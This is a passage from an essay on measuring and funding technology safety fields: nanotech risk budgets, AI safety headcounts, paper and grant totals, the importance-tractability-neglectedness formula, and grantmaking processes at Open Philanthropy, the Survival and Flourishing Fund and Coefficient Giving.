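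| Highly or substantially relevant projects in the fuller inventory | $37.8 million |
| "Highly relevant" research, by the government's estimate | $37.7 million |
| All risk research, by the government's estimate | $68 million |

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' press release *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* gives the government's estimate for highly relevant research. That estimate is almost the same as the auditors' total for the top two grades combined. The two sides may have disagreed less about how much research existed than about which of it counted as highly relevant.

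The auditors still had good reason to complain. The government's list included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, whose estimated annual budget of $28.6 million was more than twice the cost of all 62 highly relevant projects. It also included several centres for cancer nanotechnology, at more than $3 million each. Maynard thought it was right to list every project with some bearing on safety, but he objected to publishing a single total that nobody outside the government could check.

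His own figure is debatable too. He counted research on nanoparticles from any source, so the top grade includes $948,159 for a programme on "border asthma". The figure may also leave out some spending, since more than a dozen projects in that grade have no dollar amount, though perhaps some of them received no money that year. For an institute like Foresight, the most striking result is that none of the titles in the top grade mentions atomically precise manufacturing. Most are about what small particles do to lungs, skin, fish and soil.

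Maynard also compared spending with need. He estimated that the research needed to answer regulators' and companies' urgent questions would cost at least $50 million a year. The United States was spending about a quarter of that. This comparison is more informative than the 1% figure, because 1% of a research budget could be plenty for a technology that turned out nearly harmless.

### How many people work on AI safety?

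*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed public headcount for AI safety. McAleese searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents each had working on safety, counting two half-time workers as one. He estimated a total of about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in his estimate for 2022.

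Readers soon found both undercounting and overcounting. An academic who works on technical safety pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out many university researchers who do the same work without the label. Another reader, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from transformative AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The largest entry in the non-technical list is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50 people.

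Safety staff at AI companies are even harder to count. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her numbers as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. Six months earlier, McAleese had listed 25 people at OpenAI, 15 of them technical. Hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference over six months. A company's safety headcount can include the staff who stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice today, or only those who study how to control much more capable systems.

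MATS Research, which trains people for the field, paid for a fuller survey in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), by the contractor who collected the data, describes some of the difficulties. One funder of safety groups held senior positions at four of them, so a simple sum would count him four times. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, spends an estimated 10–25% of its effort on AI risk and the rest on subjects such as climate and global health. Counting a fraction of its staff is probably best, although the fraction has to be a guess.

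### How many papers?

Papers are easier to count because conferences and databases list them, but someone still has to decide which ones are about safety. *How we define AI safety tools*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in the field. ETO therefore wrote its own very broad definition and trained a model to find matching articles in a database of hundreds of millions. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers released about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023. A later table in ETO's *AI safety* credits American organisations with 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

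*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defined safety much more narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. It used a language model to assign each of 69,290 papers from ten conferences to a single class, based on the paper's title and abstract. Papers on discrimination and privacy went into an ethics class, and papers on the reliability of more limited systems went into another. Only 2,182 papers from six years counted as safety.

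In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in papers from many of the same conferences. They counted hate speech and factual errors as safety topics and found about twice Silva's share for 2025. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covered only generative AI and grouped safety with reliability, which produced the highest share of all.

| Count | Period | What it covers | Safety papers | Share of the papers examined |
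|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | AI research in general, very broad definition | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Silva | 2025 | Ten conferences, narrow definition | About 1,300 | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | 2025 | Leading machine-learning and language conferences, keywords | Over 2,000 | About 12% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | January 2020–March 2025 | Generative AI papers from universities and companies | 693 | About 16% |

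ETO counts by far the most papers but reports the smallest share, because it compares them with all AI research rather than with the output of a few leading conferences. Writers can therefore use ETO's figures to make AI safety look either neglected (2% of AI research) or crowded (45,000 papers).

The definition also affects how fast the field seems to grow. Silva found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, about thirteenfold. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that it rose from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025. They started later, but they also included subjects that researchers had been studying for years. Both counts leave out reports, blog posts and unpublished company research, where much safety work appears.

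### How much money?

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

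Even these figures depend on what the category includes. Manifund, a platform for funding projects, compared the 2025 total with Coefficient Giving's public grants database and found only $324.3 million listed for Coefficient Giving's entire transformative AI fund. The 2026 figures also include multi-year commitments, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for the laboratory Redwood Research, so some of the billion dollars will pay for work in 2027 and later.

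There is no comparable total for the whole field. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for funding that year by the work described on their websites. It attributes 86% of the $34 million total, or about $29 million, to AI. Adding Coefficient Giving's commitments brings the sum to about $380 million. The full figure must be higher, since it would include other donors, governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017.

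Adding up every organisation's budget would overstate spending on a technology's safety. If a grantmaker gives a dollar to a second fund, which gives it to a laboratory, the dollar appears in three budgets. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient Giving administer grants and manages expenses for 26 research groups. Some of its projects have nothing to do with AI. Anyone counting carefully has to count the money at one point in the chain, such as the organisation that finally spends it on research.

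### Why the next dollar does less

Neglect matters to a funder because people tend to pay for the best projects first. Later money goes to projects that are a little less promising, so a dollar usually does more in a field that has few of them. A simple way to describe this is to suppose that progress *P* grows with the logarithm of resources *R*:

*P* = *k* ln *R*

Here *k* reflects how important the problem is and how readily it yields to effort. On this assumption every doubling of resources produces the same progress, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The marginal return is the slope of the curve:

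d*P*/d*R* = *k*/*R*

If *R* rises sixfold and *k* stays the same, the next dollar does a sixth as much good. But the logarithm is only an assumption, and returns may fall more slowly. If the marginal return is proportional to 1/√*R* instead, a sixfold rise cuts it to about 41%. With Coefficient Giving's commitments as *R*, the two rules give these results:

| Year | Commitments | Marginal return if proportional to 1/*R* | Marginal return if proportional to 1/√*R* |
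|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | 100% | 100% |
| 2025 | $351 million | 48% | 69% |
| 2026 (expected) | $1 billion | 17% | 41% |

The 17% applies to the next dollar after the first billion. The $832 million added since 2024 would have a higher average return, because the earlier dollars would go to better projects. Under the logarithmic rule, that average is 36% of the 2024 marginal return.

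*R* should be the resources of the whole field, and Coefficient Giving is only one funder, so AI safety grants may not have become six times less useful in two years. If everyone else had spent a steady $200 million a year, the field would have grown from $368 million to $1.2 billion, and the marginal return would have fallen to 31% of its earlier level instead of 17%. If everyone else's spending had also grown sixfold, the 17% figure would be correct.

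The value of *k* probably also changed. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected and reports that it is finding many more opportunities worth funding. To cancel the whole decline, *k* would have to rise sixfold under the logarithmic rule but only about 2.4 times under the square-root rule. An organisation explaining why it is spending much more has an interest in believing that *k* rose. Still, AI systems did become much more capable over those two years, so some rise is plausible.

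Money may also be the wrong resource to count. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its own work, and believes there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. McAleese found that the technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate it would grow by 46% between 2024 and 2026, while Coefficient Giving's commitments grew sixfold. Under the logarithmic rule, the return to another researcher would fall to 68% of its earlier level, and the return to another dollar to 17%. The growth rates come from different sources, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a capable person deciding whether to enter the field in 2026 had more reason to think it neglected than a donor did.

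### When neglect is a poor guide

If *k* is the same for both problems, the 1/*R* rule implies that a dollar added to Foresight's revenue in 2013 would have done about 200 times as much good as one added to Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2024. That is hard to believe, and *k* may be lower for a neglected problem if people left it alone because they saw no way to make progress on it.

Experts disagreed about why progress on atomically precise manufacturing had been slow. Jones told Open Philanthropy that the main reason was the difficulty of the science, though he accepted that ambitious and uncertain projects also had trouble getting funds. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it. If Jones was right, more money would have achieved little, whereas Drexler's explanation suggested that a few well-run meetings and feasibility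 studies might have led to much more research. A funder interested only in safety also faced the problem that Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making the technology safe. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, had already proposed such agendas for AI.

When a problem is neglected, it is sensible to ask why other people have stayed away from it. Chalkidis and Søgaard try to do this for the effects of AI on users' minds, which they think safety researchers overlook. They suggest that companies concentrate on harms that the law already covers and that customers would notice, and that universities follow the companies' lead. Those reasons don't make the problem harder to solve. Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest that these harms are difficult to detect and that researchers prefer problems on which they can publish quick results, which do count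 against tractability. The list is based largely on their own impressions, but a funder could draw up a similar one for any neglected problem and see whether most of the reasons count against tractability.

The logarithm can also be wrong about very small fields. It makes the first dollar the most valuable, but a lone researcher with no colleagues, students or equipment may achieve almost nothing. The value of each additional dollar would then rise at first and fall later. One curve with this shape is *P* = *R*²/(*R*² + *c*²), where *P* is the fraction of the problem solved and *c* is the funding at which half is solved. The value of the next dollar rises until *R* reaches about 58% of *c*, when a quarter of the problem is solved, and falls after that.

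Jones's advice to Open Philanthropy is consistent with this. He thought that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field of atomically precise manufacturing. That is $15 million a year, about 18 times Foresight's 2013 revenue. A grantmaker who can afford such a programme should judge it as a whole and ignore the poor return on the first million. Somebody with $50,000 to give should be more careful about nearly empty fields, because the gift may achieve nothing unless other donors follow. AI safety has more than a thousand people working on it, so the field as a whole has probably passed this stage, though some of its branches have not.

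Measuring a field as a single total can hide neglected branches. Of about 18,000 papers at leading conferences in 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten on threats to cognition and mental health. Two were about addiction to AI systems, and none was about people losing skills by relying on them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found very little work by AI companies on the safety of agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, even though companies were rapidly building them. A donor who rejected AI safety in 2025 because it had become crowded would have missed both gaps.

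According to Open Philanthropy's account of how it selects focus areas, its staff look for important aspects of a cause that receive little support, and consider several kinds of activity before they call the cause crowded. But a topic that looks neglected in one set of papers may be studied in another. Silva found that just 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The same survey found 254 papers that focused on race, more than half of them at three ethics conferences. Silva argues that this separation is harmful, because harms that researchers classify as ethics get less attention from the people who now set priorities for AI. Either way, a funder who wanted to know whether anyone was studying racial bias in AI would have to look at both sets of conferences.

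Every part of a field will look neglected if the field is divided finely enough. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* mentions a four-member initiative that brings Buddhist contemplative insights to AI development. Few others do similar work, but that does not show whether the initiative needs more money. A funder considering a subfield has to judge separately how important it is and whether anyone can make progress on it, because the answers for AI safety as a whole may not apply.

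Finally, a count of present resources can mislead when much more money is coming. If people can do the same safety work equally well at any time before a technology arrives, its neglectedness depends on the total they will have spent by then. Annual spending on AI safety was $9 million in 2017 and grew more than fortyfold within eight years. Coefficient Giving expects another wave of donations, which by this reasoning makes its grants less valuable now.

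One argument for giving early is that organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so money they receive today is worth more to them than money that arrives in two years. A field that has grown in the meantime can also use later donations better. This is a good reason to fund training and new organisations early, but a weaker one for buying computing time or equipment that a later donor could buy just as easily. The argument also applies less to a technology that is far away. Open Philanthropy noted in 2015 that atomically precise manufacturing received little attention but did not yet pose a significant risk, and that nobody could tell how much attention it would receive as it matured. The interviewees expected a long warning, so the low spending in 2015 was less worrying than it would have been for a technology about to arrive.

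## Ranking technologies and dividing the money

Work on a dangerous and neglected technology can still be a poor use of a donor's money if nobody knows how to make the technology safer. To rank several technologies, an institute has to combine its judgments of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Karnofsky developed the three criteria around 2013, according to *ITN framework*, an entry in a reference work on effective altruism, and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned them into a formula in late 2014.

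### The three-factor formula

A funder wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do. As *formalizing the cause prioritization framework* sets out, the formula splits this into importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The percentage of the problem solved is on the bottom of one fraction and the top of the next, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

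Here is an example with invented numbers for two technologies:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 100,000 healthy years of life | 1,000,000 healthy years of life |
| Share of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Present spending | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Increase in resources from one extra dollar | 0.00001% | 0.0000001% |
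| Good done by one extra dollar | 0.005 healthy years | 0.0005 healthy years |
| Cost of one healthy year | $200 | $2,000 |

If technology B is ten times as important as technology A and equally tractable, but already receives 100 times as much money, an extra dollar does ten times as much good when spent on A. A funder who thought B was twenty times as tractable as A would spend the dollar on B instead.

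The formula holds whatever the returns to spending look like. If returns are logarithmic, tractability stays the same as a field grows and only neglectedness falls. If returns diminish faster than logarithmically, tractability falls too, and the funder has to estimate it again.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean a tenfold increase, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A problem that receives $10 million a year gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion gets 4. AI safety's neglectedness score has fallen by about four points since 2017, when the whole field spent about $9 million. That is a hundredfold drop in neglectedness, so AI safety keeps its place in the ranking only if it has become more important or more tractable.

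### Objections to the formula

Critics of the formula point out that anyone who knew all three ratios would already know the answer. Its defenders agree, but think the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. For example, hardly anyone could say how much good $1,000 would do in AI safety research, but people can at least count what the field spends now and argue separately about what doubling it would achieve.

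Double counting is a more practical problem. Suppose someone judges tractability by asking how much of the problem the next million dollars would solve. In the example above, the answer for B is already 100 times lower than for A, because B is crowded. If they then mark B down again for being crowded, A looks 1,000 times better than B instead of ten times. 80,000 Hours accepts that informal versions of the method can go wrong in this way. The formula avoids the mistake only if people keep to its definition of tractability, which uses a percentage increase in resources.

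The formula fails for a field with no money, because a single dollar would be an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours therefore assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This assumption is crude, but it would have been about right for atomically precise manufacturing in 2013.

The scores also look more precise than they are. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems are at least four points apart, and treats a gap of three points or less as more of a close call. Three points is a factor of about 32, so a twofold difference between two technologies is too small to justify moving money from one to the other.

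Much of the uncertainty comes from comparing different kinds of good. On the 80,000 Hours scale, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01% scores ten points, the same as saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. Someone who thinks this overvalues cutting extinction risk by a factor of 100 would subtract four points from its score. A new technology's importance may lie almost entirely in a small chance of catastrophe, so this judgment can decide where it ranks.

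A cause's rank depends partly on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one, as malaria does against global health, so a motivated person can raise a problem's score by redefining it. Funders also pay for projects rather than whole causes, so the quality of a particular grant may matter more than the average quality of its cause. In its career advice, 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. If grants vary as much as people do, an excellent project in a mediocre cause will often achieve more than an ordinary project in the best one.

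Funders can instead compare projects directly by looking at what similar ones have achieved. 80,000 Hours recommends this where the data exist, but finds it extremely hard for original research, political advocacy and fields with no well-studied methods. Most work on emerging technologies falls into these categories. A ranking of causes is therefore most useful for deciding where to look for projects, and a funder should be ready to ignore it when a very good project turns up elsewhere.

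### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI in 2016

Open Philanthropy chose AI after years of informal discussion. Karnofsky and his colleagues had known MIRI since at least 2011, when it was still the Singularity Institute, and they also spoke to Tallinn, one of its major donors. When they began their shallow investigation of AI, they already knew the arguments for concern and wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with them. They paused it when they heard that the Future of Life Institute was organising a conference on the subject, attended the conference, and resumed after the institute published an open letter and a list of research priorities.

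In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this figure moderately robust, and was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify the work even at 10%. He could think of nothing else that was as likely to change the world so much in that time and whose best and worst outcomes were so far apart. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions. He would still have funded work on transformative AI if he had thought its chance of arriving within 20 years was negligible, but with lower priority.

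Karnofsky thought the cause was highly neglected, even though AI research was a large and growing field. Only a few organisations focused on the risks. Most had ties to effective altruism, and their staff overlapped little with mainstream AI researchers. Elon Musk had paid for most of a grant programme at the Future of Life Institute but had since turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

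His main doubt had long been tractability. He had expected AI methods to change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would be irrelevant. This worried him less once he took a 20-year timescale seriously, and conversations with researchers had persuaded him that they could already work on useful problems. These included teaching systems to learn what people value, stopping them from tampering with their own rewards, and making them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Even if none of this research proved useful, funding it would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks.

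Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but few senior staff, and Karnofsky saw few AI grants that were ready to make. He still decided to put more of that scarce senior staff time into AI that year than into any other focus area, hoping to find better grants later.

Over a couple of months, he and his colleagues also approached AI researchers they did not know well, and tried especially hard to find critics. They requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected and came away slightly more positive about the plan. This is weak evidence, because most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question and anyone talking to a possible funder of their field has a reason to be agreeable. A few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected were highly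 sceptical also declined to talk.

Karnofsky ended with a list of reservations:

- His forecast was highly debatable, and he had not been able to publish all the reasons for it.
- Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber", with its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its views.
- Publicity might lead to exaggerated media coverage and premature regulation.
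- AI companies and academics might do all the necessary work anyway.
- It might be futile to plan for a distant and poorly understood risk.
- Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent.

The echo chamber was a serious worry because Karnofsky also cited the organisation's connections in effective altruism as a reason it was well placed to do the work. Those connections gave the staff access to the people who had thought longest about AI risk, but people who spend years on a risk usually found it convincing to begin with. The 25 conversations were a sensible way to correct for this, though they came after the staff had formed their plans.

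### AI and nanotechnology side by side

Open Philanthropy had published its nanotechnology investigation a year earlier. The two cases differed in several ways:

| | AI, 2016 | Atomically precise manufacturing, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, though it might be more than 100 years away | Possible within a decade given heavy investment, according to two interviewees; further off, according to the other three; no probability from the staff |
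| Existing safety research agenda | Agendas from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute | None that Drexler knew of |
| Work possible at once | Technical safety research, policy analysis, fellowships and workshops | Meetings on feasibility, early policy research, support for development, monitoring |
| Effect of speeding progress | Probably good on balance, but with serious risks | Staff highly uncertain whether it would be desirable |
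| Chance of surprise | Rapid and unexpected progress possible | Very low for a close observer, unless a government worked in secret |
| Research field | Large, with academic and corporate money | No focused effort |

The staff never published a direct comparison, so their reasons for the choice must be partly inferred. Timing probably mattered a good deal. Karnofsky's case for prioritizing AI concerned the next 20 years, whereas the staff saw no significant risk from nanotechnology yet. They could also expect some warning, which made waiting less risky.

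The kind of work available to fund probably mattered just as much. A grantmaker could pay a computer scientist to study how AI systems tamper with their rewards without bringing transformative AI much closer. For nanotechnology, the most obvious projects would have helped people build the factory, or at least agree on how to build it. The staff listed as an open question whether any work at the time could usefully reduce the risks directly, rather than speed up the technology or improve forecasts of it. They also thought policy research might have little effect until scientists agreed on whether the factory was feasible.

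The lack of a research agenda is a weaker reason not to fund a field than it seems, because developing an agenda takes money. AI safety had agendas by 2015 partly because Tallinn and other donors had already paid people to think about the subject, which helped make it a tractable problem for Open Philanthropy. Drexler had at least one idea that researchers could have developed, which was to design factories that could make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. A modest grant might have been enough to find out whether a determined person could remove such a restriction.

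Neither document gives a probability that atomically precise manufacturing would arrive by a certain date, so readers can't check how far apart the staff thought the two technologies were. It is also unclear how much the staff's greater knowledge of AI mattered. Two of their scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, were machine learning researchers, and Open Philanthropy had Daniel Dewey ready to work on AI. The nanotechnology study relied on five interviews. More research might have lowered or raised the staff's opinion of nanotechnology, but a technology is unlikely to move up a funder's ranking once the funder stops studying it.

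### From a ranking to a budget

The top cause in a ranking should not necessarily get all the money. Suppose that *A* dollars go to one technology and *B* to another, and that the total good done is *a* ln *A* + *b* ln *B*, where *a* and *b* combine importance and tractability. The best division makes the next dollar equally useful in both places:

*a*/*A* = *b*/*B*

The money should therefore be divided in proportion to *a* and *b*. If *a* is three times *b* and there is $100 million in all, $75 million should go to the first technology and $25 million to the second. But these totals include what other funders spend. If others already spend $60 million on the first technology and nothing on the second, a funder with the remaining $40 million should give $15 million to the first and $25 million to the second, even though it ranks the second lower.

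By this reasoning, Open Philanthropy should have given nanotechnology some money. A good reason not to is that each new cause takes staff time before any grant is made, because staff have to learn the field, meet the researchers and judge their proposals. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says that each person can work on only one or two problems, though a large community should probably spread its people across several.

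Shallow investigations can save years of work, because staff can drop most subjects before studying any in depth. But a brief look is most likely to miss a subject whose promise only a specialist would see. Staff can also reject a subject because of when they happened to look at it.

Once it has chosen a cause, Open Philanthropy practises what it calls "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. If a funder makes ten grants of $1 million, each with a 10% chance of doing $100 million worth of good and otherwise doing none, the grants will do $100 million of good in total on average. Ten safe grants that do $3 million of good each would do only $30 million. But there is a 35% chance that all ten risky grants fail. A funder with 50 such grants would see at least one success more than 99% of the time, so the method suits a large funder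 much better than a small one. It also makes poor judgment hard to detect, because long runs of failures are expected even when a funder chooses well.

Warren Weaver, who took over the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932, focused its funding much more narrowly. *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), an essay by an admirer of his methods, reports that for about two decades he put roughly 80% of the division's budget into what became molecular biology. The field had no name until he gave it one in 1938. Physicists' tools had recently transformed chemistry, and he thought they could do the same for biology, where the optical microscope was still almost the only instrument. Before he arrived, the division had funded the best proposals across broad areas until the money ran out. Weaver thought this spread the money too thinly to have much effect.

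For the first five years, many of the key experiments failed or barely worked. By 1965, however, work in molecular biology had won 18 Nobel Prizes, 15 of them for work by people Rockefeller had supported, on average about two decades before the prize. This shows that Weaver found good scientists early, but not how much later their discoveries would have come without him, because a funder who spends so heavily on a small field will end up supporting most of the people in it. *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* also chooses Weaver because he succeeded, and people rarely write favorably about funders who spent 20 years on a field that came to nothing.

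The example is still useful to an institute choosing a technology, because it shows how long a good bet can look like a bad one. But Weaver could watch for discoveries, while a safety funder hopes that a catastrophe will not happen. If it doesn't, it may be impossible to tell whether the grants worked or the danger was never real.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

Open Philanthropy's staff argued their way to a decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses software that Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed together, as Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains. The "S" stands for simulation. A round works roughly like this:

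1. An organisation sends in an application, which also counts as a request for a "speculation grant", an early payment that usually arrives within a month of approval. People whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers trusts decide on these requests. An applicant who receives one is guaranteed a place in the round.
2. The independent assessors, called recommenders, read the applications and declare any conflicts of interest. They cannot fund an applicant with whom they have a conflict.
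3. For each application, a recommender enters a curve that shows how much good each additional dollar would do. In earlier rounds the recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the bend of the curve in between.
4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements in a series of meetings and change their curves if they wish.
5. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, which show how much he values letting each one direct another dollar.
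6. The software divides the budget in small steps. In earlier rounds each step was $1,000. It went to the recommender whom Tallinn valued most at that point, and then to the application which that recommender valued most.
7. Tallinn makes any final adjustments. He may reject a recommendation or fund something that nobody recommended.

Survival and Flourishing Fund staff say that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Applications without one are rarely evaluated, so this figure doesn't mean that nearly every applicant gets one.

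An invented example shows how the division works. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $60,000 to divide among three projects in steps of $10,000. Tallinn trusts them equally, so they take turns. The value they place on a dollar falls in a straight line to zero:

| Project | Ana: value of first dollar | Ana: no use beyond | Ben: value of first dollar | Ben: no use beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | $50,000 | 4 | $40,000 |
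| Y | 5 | $50,000 | 5 | $50,000 |
| Z | 0 | – | 9 | $30,000 |

Ana gives her first $10,000 to X. Ben gives his to Z, where the value of another dollar then falls from 9 to 6. Ana still values X at 8, so she chooses it again, and Ben chooses Z again. On her last turn, Ana values X at 6 and Y at 5, so she gives her last $10,000 to X. Ben now values Z at only 3, so he gives his last $10,000 to Y. In the end, X has $30,000, Z has $20,000 and Y has $10,000.

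If the software had averaged the two sets of values before making the same six steps, X would still have received $30,000, but Y would have received $20,000 and Z $10,000. Both recommenders rather like Y, while Ben loves Z and Ana thinks it is worthless. Compared with averaging, taking turns favors a project that one person loves. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), this is deliberate, and the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

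The method protects unusual ideas from a committee that would settle on whatever nobody minds, but it also lets through projects that most of the group would reject. In 2024 two recommenders publicly disowned a recommendation of $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, which received the money anyway. The risk of backing a bad project grows with the number of recommenders. If each of twelve people had a 5% chance of badly overrating a useless project, and they erred independently, the chance that at least one of them would overrate it would be 46%. Discussion should reduce this risk, but a recommender who remains enthusiastic does not need to persuade anyone else.

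The fund partly corrects for this with a simulated recommender, which uses the average of everyone's curves. This accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The research group FAR AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 this way, which suggests fairly broad support. The Foresight Institute received nothing this way, and $142,000 of its $175,000 came from a three-person panel specifically assigned to look for work that protects human freedom.

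Applicants can also gain by asking for more. Suppose two projects have the same value for the first dollar, but one could use $100,000 and the other $400,000. If the money runs out when the value of another dollar has fallen by half, the smaller project gets $50,000 and the larger one $200,000. That split is right if the larger project can use the money. If its applicants only asked for more than they could use, the recommenders have to notice and change that project's curve.

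The curves affect the size of the budget as well as how it is divided. The total for Tallinn's 2025 round was well above the fund's estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The fund had estimated $2 million to $4 million each for the freedom panel and a panel on fairness. The freedom panel's recommendations came to $13.99 million, and the fairness panel's came to slightly under $2 million. These totals depend on Tallinn's curves as well as the recommenders', so it is unclear from them whether the freedom panel had better applications or he trusted its members more.

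### Faster decisions at Coefficient Giving

A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months. By 2026, Coefficient Giving could make grants much faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's account of scaling up its AI work. The staff also shortened their investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. They approved an initial $10 million within 12 days of the first conversation for Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

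The organisation also makes larger grants. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will research how to align AI with human aims. This is its largest AI safety grant so far, about 16% of the $1 billion it expected to commit to the field that year. More than half of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

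Ten years earlier, Karnofsky had wanted his staff to seek a lot of advice and think carefully before making any major AI grant, because it would be easy to do harm. Coefficient Giving has since gained a decade of experience, but the main argument for speed is that there may be little time left. A six-month delay uses up a fortieth of the time available if transformative AI is 20 years away, and a sixth if it is three years away. A short timeline justifies quick decisions on work that has to come before transformative AI, but it is a weaker reason to decide quickly on a grant that could backfire, since a mistake would be harder to correct in three years than in 20.

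Requiring fewer signatures also makes the process a little more like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, because an enthusiastic grantmaker has fewer colleagues to convince. The risk seems reasonable for the Tsimerman grant, which was only a first instalment and, at $10 million, about 1% of the year's total, but a mistake over Resolution would cost 16 times as much.

### Too few grantmakers or too high a bar?

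Coefficient Giving believes its main constraint is a shortage of staff. By a rough estimate, 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time. The organisation expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. Former and current staff say that good proposals have waited too long or failed because nobody had time to review them properly. They also say that when they cannot fill a post, money usually stays in the bank for another year.

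Critics doubt that it takes a rare expert to make these grants, since they can name well-known safety organisations that could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary recommenders, some without long experience in AI safety, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of part-time work. Coefficient Giving could presumably copy this method if the recommenders' judgments are good, and critics say the fund should stop using it if they are bad.

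Coefficient Giving's grantmakers give several reasons why some organisations don't get more of its money. Some organisations refuse or limit its funding because they want a wider range of donors. Others could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. A third group has only recently become able to spend more, or is waiting for somebody to review it. Only this last group is short of money because there are too few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, so it would still withhold some money however many people it hired.

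The two sides are partly talking about different work. Recommenders can choose among finished applications fairly quickly. But Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for gaps in the field, designs an organisation to fill each one and then finds someone to run it. This takes far more time per dollar spent, and temporary recommenders would struggle to do it.

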